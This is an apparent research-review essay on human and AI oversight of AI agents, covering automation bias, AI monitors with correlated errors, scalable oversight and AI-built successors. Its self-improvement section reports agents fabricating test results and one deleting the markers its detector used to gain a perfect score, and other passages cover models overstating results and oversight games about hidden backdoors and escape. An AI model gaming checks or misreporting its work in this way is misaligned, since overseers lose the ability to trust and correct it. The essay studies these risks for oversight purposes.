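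In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a program they have just made. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to score lower on these questions.

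AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares an experiment with 211 people to trials on 1,222 people. In the experiment, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and people who asked for explanations benefited most. In the trials, help lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, and the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

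These studies all measure skill or understanding, which an overseer may need to catch an AI system's mistakes, but none measures how many mistakes people catch.

### Studies of oversight itself

In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, with a far higher error rate than in real use, so the figures don't apply directly to clinics, but they show strong automation bias even among experts.

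For agents, the most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests for permission, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. These rates come from different people, but the decline is what approval fatigue would produce.

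An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with the automatic check, a change in which it had a commercial interest. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. People guarding their own systems may well be more careful, though Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests.

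### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic had published more encouraging figures in February 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

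Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That would improve oversight, because people would spend their attention on the moments that matter. But the same figures could come from weaker oversight of harder work. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the agent may then make more mistakes. In the invented example below, two experienced users interrupt equally often.

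| Per 1,000 turns | New user | Experienced user with better aim | Experienced user with weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes by the agent | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Mistakes the user stops | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Interruptions for other reasons | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| All interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Mistakes the user misses | 20 | 5 | 130 |

People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, people gave missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default setting they disliked from the start.

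To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the share of serious mistakes that users at each level of experience stop before the mistakes cause harm, on equally hard tasks. They could plant harmless mistakes, as in the August experiment, or have independent reviewers examine a random sample of the turns that users let pass. They should also follow the same people over time, since users who reach 750 sessions may be those for whom the agent worked well from the start.

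### Rotation, drills and deliberate friction

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between assisted and unassisted work, along with breaks and shared shifts, but they haven't tested these measures. The colonoscopy studies offer indirect evidence. The Polish doctors were already alternating between procedures with and without AI, and their unaided detection still fell, so occasional manual work may not be enough. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out that a longer spell without AI restores any lost skill.

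Where working by hand is too risky, people can practise in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should practise general problem-solving strategies instead of memorising a response to each alarm. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who worked with deliberately faulty AI code reported that it gave them practice in reading and repairing programs, though this is their own impression and not a test result. Classroom training alone looks less promising. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

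Deliberate friction makes people think before they accept a machine's answer, for instance by having them record their own decision first. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking reduced how much they handed over to AI assistants, though people who rely less on an assistant don't necessarily catch more of its errors. The friction also has to come at the right moment. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a few substantial choices than with a stream of small ones. People may also dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, as Mitchell and colleagues concede, so companies that sell agents have a reason to leave the friction out.

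Planted errors can both train supervisors and measure their performance. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often only to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The utility could avoid some of this distrust by telling the engineer that her approval queue will sometimes contain a planted faulty revision that can't reach the pumps. One a week would take her a few minutes, and after a year the managers would have about fifty results showing how often she catches them.

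## AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Managers can use planted faults to measure how often the engineer misses a bad revision, but this doesn't give her more time to review them. The utility could have another AI model read all forty revisions a day and pass her only the doubtful ones. This monitor wouldn't get tired, and companies that run many agents already rely on such monitors. The engineer would keep control only if the monitor caught the faults she cares about, and she would need a way to check that without reading every revision herself.

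### Before and after an action

Oversight usually has several layers. An automatic check blocks any action that would break a rule, such as a limit of 6 bar on any pump command. A monitor then reviews what the agent has done, looking for problems that no simple rule covers. People decide what to do about the cases that the monitor escalates, and they set the rules for the layers below.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows all of an agent's work on a task, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user wouldn't have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that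 involves tools.

When AI systems monitor other AI systems, very few cases reach a person. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor read tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by the company's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out any problem that both the employees and the monitor missed.

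Someone who sees only escalated cases learns how often the monitor raises false alarms, but nothing about what it lets through. The escalation threshold also determines which cases she sees, just as the definition of a major revision determines what the utility's engineer sees. Raising the threshold might cut her cases from six a day to one. The shorter queue would look like an improvement, but the monitor would be making five decisions a day that she used to make.

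### What automated code review adds

Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs. Because the company's engineers had let all of those bugs through, this is evidence that automated review adds to what people already catch.

The figure covers only bugs that later caused an incident, so it excludes bugs that nobody has found yet. It also doesn't count false alarms. The utility's agents install about 14,600 revisions a year. If 1% of them, or 146, were faulty, and a monitor caught a third of those but also flagged 5% of the sound ones, it would raise about 49 real warnings and 723 false ones. Only about one warning in 16 would be real, and an engineer who noticed this might soon stop reading them. Anthropic's figure is based on the assumption that somebody would have acted on each warning.

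Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers made, but Claude now writes most of the code that the Claude reviewer reads. A model may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which models trained as critics caught more bugs than unaided people did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

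In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed them. The reviewer could rewrite a program but not run it. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed their tests from 71.6% to 89.7%, and GPT-5.5's review of its own programs raised it to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed three programs and broke thirteen. A reviewer that can only raise warnings can't break working programs in this way, although its warnings can still waste people's time.

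### Two monitors with the same blind spot

If one monitor misses too much, the utility can add a second. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if each monitor misses a share *p* of faults and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 if the two monitors' errors are independent, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. At 0.5, both monitors miss 5.5% of faulty revisions (0.01 + 0.045). The second monitor then catches only 45% of what the first one missed, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. About eight of the utility's 146 faulty revisions a year would get past both monitors, compared with one or two if the errors were independent.

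Buying monitors from different developers may only modestly reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often any two of 15 open-weight models both accepted the same false statement. Errors in judgements read from the models' internal activity correlated at 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At those correlations, two monitors that each miss 10% of problems would both miss 4.2% of them if they came from the same family and 3.3% if from different families.

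The measured improvement was smaller still. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' judgements, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, partly because some models were more accurate than others. The utility would learn more by testing a particular pair on known faults than by checking that the two models came from different companies.

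### How much models' errors overlap

Other studies also found a large overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

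Models also tend to favor answers from models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model marked answers from a small Qwen model and a Llama model. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

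Adding more monitors soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth is

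*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. However many more judges joined the panel, the number could not exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. By Kohli's estimate, ten people doing the same task were worth 5.8 votes. The sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review.

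The evidence on AI code review is mixed on whether adding a second model helps. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models largely found the same bugs in 150 code samples, and adding a second reviewer mostly added false alarms. In 19 of the samples, none of the five found anything. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. A review by the model that had written the work, followed by one from a different model, caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song also had to discard some records of doubtful origin.

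Even correct correlations between the failures of every pair of systems don't determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of faults, and the correlation between any two monitors' misses is 0.5. The share of faults that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, depending on how much the faults missed by each pair overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs.

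Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. The engineer could ask each monitor whether a revision keeps the hospital's pressure above 2 bar, and separately whether it lets the pressure fall to 2 bar or lower. Only one yes can be right, so if both monitors answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The test misses a shared error when each monitor's two answers are wrong but consistent with each other.

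### Who checks the checker?

A monitor is an AI system too, and some people conclude that machine supervision can never give people control. Their argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system can make serious mistakes, so something has to check its work.
2. People can't check all of it, because there is too much, so an AI monitor does most of the checking.
3. The monitor can also make serious mistakes, so something has to check the monitor.
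4. People can't check everything the monitor does either, since it reads as much as the agents write. Another AI system has to do it.
5. The same is true of that system and of every one after it. The chain therefore either goes on for ever or ends in a system that nobody has checked.

A chain of AI systems that check one another can end with a person if each check is easier than the one before and the last is easy enough for a person to do well. In financial auditing, for example, an auditor tests a sample of the invoices that a company's accountants have entered, and an inspector later examines a few of the auditor's files. The argument that every monitor needs another monitor, without end, rests on the assumption that checking a monitor takes as much work as the monitoring itself.

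At the utility, the monitor reads 14,600 revisions a year. To test the monitor, the engineer could plant 100 revisions whose faults she knows and count how many it misses, which takes her far less time than judging 100 unfamiliar revisions. Planted faults include only the kinds that somebody has thought of, so an outside specialist could also examine 300 randomly chosen revisions that the monitor had passed, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. If the specialist found no faults, then by the rule of three, the true rate of faulty revisions among those the monitor passed would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

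Oversight fails if the checker has a reason to overlook what it finds. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress then set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Similarly, a firm that sells both AI agents and the system that monitors them has a commercial reason not to look hard for the monitor's failures. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

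The reply also fails if the next check isn't easier. A short program can check a long mathematical proof, but no such program can judge whether a plan to rebuild the city's mains is wise. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes several proposals for making such judgements easier. In these, models compete, for instance by arguing against each other, to bring out information that a weaker judge would miss.

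### When the overseer is weaker

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated *d* points below an opponent should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of games, or one in 11 when the gap is 400 points. The researchers had many models play four different games against one another and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. From those lines they predicted how often the overseer would win against a model whose general ability was 400 points higher.

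| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in an invented story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. More promisingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, while the debaters became no better at persuading them.

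The predictions allow for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable model 10 times in 11 and a model 400 points stronger half the time. With one intermediate model, each step covers 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points each, the figure falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail.

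If the overseer starts with no advantage, one step of oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. A chain of AI overseers therefore helps only where overseeing is easier than getting past the overseer. The auditors' reply depends on the same condition.

Engels and colleagues didn't run a chain, so their success rates are extrapolations. They assume that the lines stay straight for stronger models and that failures at different steps are independent. If failures tended to occur together, they would do less harm to a chain, because a single failure is enough to break it. Shared errors have the opposite effect on two monitors reading the same revision, since a fault gets past them only if both miss it. The games were also simple, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to.

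*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Research on them continues, however, and Anthropic has had agents do some of that research.

### What the people in charge still have to know

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as both understanding a process and controlling it. A company whose monitors work well may keep control, since people can still halt the agents or change the rules, but lose understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this by having an independent auditor pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. They would need to know the work's design and behaviour thoroughly, but not why the AI model's internal workings produce what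 they do. If they failed, work on it would stop until they could explain it, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything.

This would end the chain of checks with people whom other people have tested. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that requires it. It would slow down the teams it caught, and a company racing others might not volunteer for it. Because the audits work by sampling, they are better at finding widespread ignorance than at finding a single component that nobody understands.

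People need to understand the technology partly because they have to tell monitors what to look for. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models did only slightly better than chance at a simple checking task. The more capable models did not do noticeably better, but telling the models what to compare removed most of the shortfall. At the utility, two excellent monitors with independent errors would both approve the revision that leaves water standing for four days if their instructions mentioned only pressure and cost. Someone who knows that chlorine decays in standing water would have to include that in the instructions.

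## AI systems that build their successors

At the water utility, one AI model may write the pump software, review it and summarise it for the engineer. The company that supplies the model uses the current version to help build the next one. If the pump software contains a mistake, the engineer can ask a sound model to look for it. A flaw in the next model is harder to catch, because that model will write, review and summarise the software, and the flaw could affect all three tasks.

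Agents can shape a new model without designing any of its parts, by writing the examples it learns from, grading its answers during training or devising the tests it has to pass. Traits can pass from one model to another through training examples that seem unrelated to those traits. In a 2025 experiment, researchers told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model.

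*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Such a machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

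### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built in 2025, is a small example of a system that modifies itself. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Schmidhuber's program would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful, but such proofs are rarely possible with real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests its changes, and keeps a growing collection of versions from which it creates new ones.

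1. The collection starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the collection, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at coding problems and suggests an improvement. The parent then edits its own program to make that improvement.
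4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the collection, even if it scores lower than its parent.
5. The system goes back to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. The language model stayed the same, so all of the gain came from the program around it, which now had better editing tools and generated several solutions to choose from.

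Some of the agents claimed to have run tests they hadn't run, and made up the results. The researchers tried to select against this by scoring agents on how rarely they did it. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's program printed whenever it actually used a tool. One agent deleted the code that printed the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. The detector then found no false reports, and the agent got a perfect score.

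The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change and could read the program. A change to the billions of trained numbers inside a model would have been much harder to catch. The agent could cheat this way because it was allowed to edit code that was part of the measuring equipment. The same risk is the reason for giving the utility's stop switch its own wires.

### How much of the research Claude does

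AI companies now use agents to help build their models. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and each engineer merges eight times as much code as before, but that increase overstates the gain in productivity. An agent may write 400 lines to get the same result a person would have gotten with 50.

Anthropic published other evidence in June that comes closer to research. Its staff asked agents to work on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong one gets 80% when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 70% when it learns from the weak one's answers, the method has recovered half the gap. Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4% in this example.

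The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the agents designed every experiment, and their computing cost about $18,000, which is cheap by the standards of AI research.

Skill at choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and had Claude propose a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's proposal or the researcher's actual next step was better. The judge preferred the best model's proposal 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, it preferred the models' proposals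 only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure shows how often Claude would choose better than researchers in everyday work, because that depends on how often the researchers go wrong. If both rates held, Claude would choose better more than half the time only if fewer than about a third of the researchers' moves were strong. The judge was also a Claude model, and may have favoured moves it would have made itself.

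In September Anthropic rated its research on a scale from AL0 to AL5, on which a higher level means that AI does more of the work. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, devised the scale, but Anthropic assigned the ratings itself and, when it published them, was still planning to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. "Led" is also open to judgement, because either Claude or an engineer could be said to have led if the engineer sets a goal, lets Claude work for two days and then rejects half of the result.

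### What METR found

The fullest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. The public version centres on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

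That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and AI systems may be improving faster at these than at messier work.

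METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about AI's role, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

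Mowshowitz notes that the data on released models could also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again, while a faster trend would keep adding up.

### Can AI invent better methods?

A sceptic could accept all of these figures and still doubt that AI is close to building its own successor, because speeding up experiments that people thought of is different from thinking of them. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported Epoch AI's test of whether models can come up with new research ideas. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models'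 best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also tended to overstate their results, which is a serious fault in a system that reports on its own research.

Epoch's and METR's results are compatible. Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through major new ideas, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents could double the pace of progress without inventing much. But if progress eventually requires another idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, fixing problems faster won't produce it. Epoch compared the models with only one human invention, so the 15% may be a poor guide to how they would do on others.

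OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to Chan and Huamani.

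### Does the acceleration feed itself?

If AI makes AI research faster, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this loop may already be strong. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation. She argues that doubling the overall pace requires making researchers much more than twice as fast.

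Suppose half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from better methods. If training runs go on growing at the old rate while total progress doubles, better methods have to contribute 1.5 units a year where they used to contribute 0.5, so researchers must find them three times as fast. Finding them takes labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

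√(*L* × *C*)

and tripling it without more computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the necessary increase at four to nine times, and then at about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. By her account, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Small errors in this calculation's inputs become large errors in its result. If overall progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.4, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour has to rise by a factor of only 3.2. The agreement with the staff's own reports isn't strong support either. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report had already found that the company's staff survey provided little information about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

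Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the effective number of researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third takes just under 7. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years, so something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to stop the process. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI does more of the research.

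METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect in advance and hard to rule out. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The extrapolation is a reason to prepare now, but it assumes that research won't get much harder just as AI takes over more of it.

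### Does each generation keep what people intended?

Faster development also means more generations, each of which might lose a trait that people wanted to keep, such as honesty about mistakes or a willingness to be switched off. If each generation keeps the trait with probability *p*, the chance that it survives *n* generations is *p*^*n*. When *p* is 0.99, the chance that it survives fifty generations is 0.61. An outside check that catches and corrects nine failures in ten cuts the risk in each generation from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance of survival to 0.95.

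The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that generation fifty has the trait |
|---|---|
| 1% risk of loss in every generation | 0.61 |
| The same, and a check corrects nine losses in ten | 0.95 |
| The same, and a check corrects five losses in ten | 0.78 |
| The risk starts at 1% and doubles every ten generations | 0.04 |
| The risk starts at 1% and halves every ten generations | 0.82 |
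| 1% risk, and each generation has a 10% chance of restoring a lost trait | 0.91 |

All of these figures are correct only if the risk in each generation is independent of the others. The 1% might instead reflect doubt about whether a company's training method works at all. In that case, a method that preserved the trait once would keep preserving it, and the chance after fifty generations would still be 0.99. Real risks probably lie between these two cases, because a company changes some of its methods with each model and keeps others.

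A check is less reliable if it is more likely to fail when the fault it looks for is present. A check that now catches nine in ten cases where a model has lost a desired trait might catch fewer once models can recognise it, or once an earlier model that had lost the trait has helped to write it. The owner of a chain of AI models therefore gains most from checks that the models can't influence.

Anthropic considers it possible that later models will discover ways to correct faults that people couldn't, but also that today's rare faults will become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control. Which happens probably depends on the trait. If a new model got worse at finding security holes, its test scores would fall, and people or agents would try to fix it. If it became less willing to accept correction, it might not identify that as a fault. The chance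 of repair, 10% in the table, could then be close to zero for the trait that matters most to control.

A gradual change is harder to notice than a sudden loss. Suppose each model reports its own mistakes 99% as often as the model before it. A tester comparing two consecutive versions would probably miss the difference, but the fiftieth successor would report its mistakes only 61% as often as the original. Testers can detect this change by comparing every model with the same written standard or the same old model.

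Each model gets only some of its traits from its predecessor, which limits the argument so far. Developers still train new models largely on text that people wrote and test them against standards that people set, so each generation gets some of its traits from people rather than from the previous model. That protection weakens as AI systems write more of the training examples, do more of the grading and choose more of the tests.

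### Human sign-off before each successor

OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These are the most important decisions, but people increasingly base them on agents' experiments and summaries. A research director who picks from five proposals drafted by Claude is in much the same position as the utility's engineer, who approved the only repair the agents showed her.

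One proposal is to require named people to approve each successor. This is more practical than asking people to approve an agent's every action, because a company builds only a few major models a year. Reviewers could spend weeks on each, order their own tests and refuse to rely on anything the previous model had prepared. The delay would reduce the company's lead over its competitors, and the reviewers might be under pressure to approve a model that had already cost a lot to train.

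The rule would also have to define a successor. A company that updates a model a little every week may never reach a point that clearly calls for a signature. Approval only before public release would come too late, because companies use their strongest models internally first, including to build the next ones. A better rule would require a signature before a model may work on its successor, and another before the company begins a large training run based on that work.

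### Public measurements and thresholds

Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish the information outsiders need to judge this work: how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety; the share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Reuters adds that when work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher.

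CSET objects that the public now depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The same measurements would be more useful if companies were legally required to report them and couldn't dismiss the auditors.

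Measurements also need to lead to action. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which it defines as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models may also have crossed a related early-warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A threshold gives little protection if the company that set it also decides when it has been crossed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concludes that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to do more.

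### A verified slowdown or a ban

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. At the time, Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company would behave this way if it wanted everyone to slow down but feared losing its place by doing so alone, though the behaviour may also look hypocritical. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research.

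A company can pause alone, as OpenAI briefly did in September, but its rivals may then catch up. Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown needs several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. They also have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic says it would expect to join such a pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

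Rivals can accept inspections, as they did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed. AI development is harder to inspect because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, whereas a missile has few other uses. The largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, but smaller experiments, in which agents look for better methods, could continue inside an ordinary commercial service. A slowdown would therefore be easier to verify if it limited big training runs, though it would leave out some of the research that makes those runs more productive.

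A ban on AI systems building their successors would be simpler to state, but legislators would have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, which Lorica calls an open question. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the Gemini models it runs on by 1%. A law broad enough to forbid that would also forbid much routine programming at every AI company. A law against fully autonomous development would, on Anthropic's figures, forbid nothing Anthropic does today, and a company could comply by having one person click "approve" at each stage.

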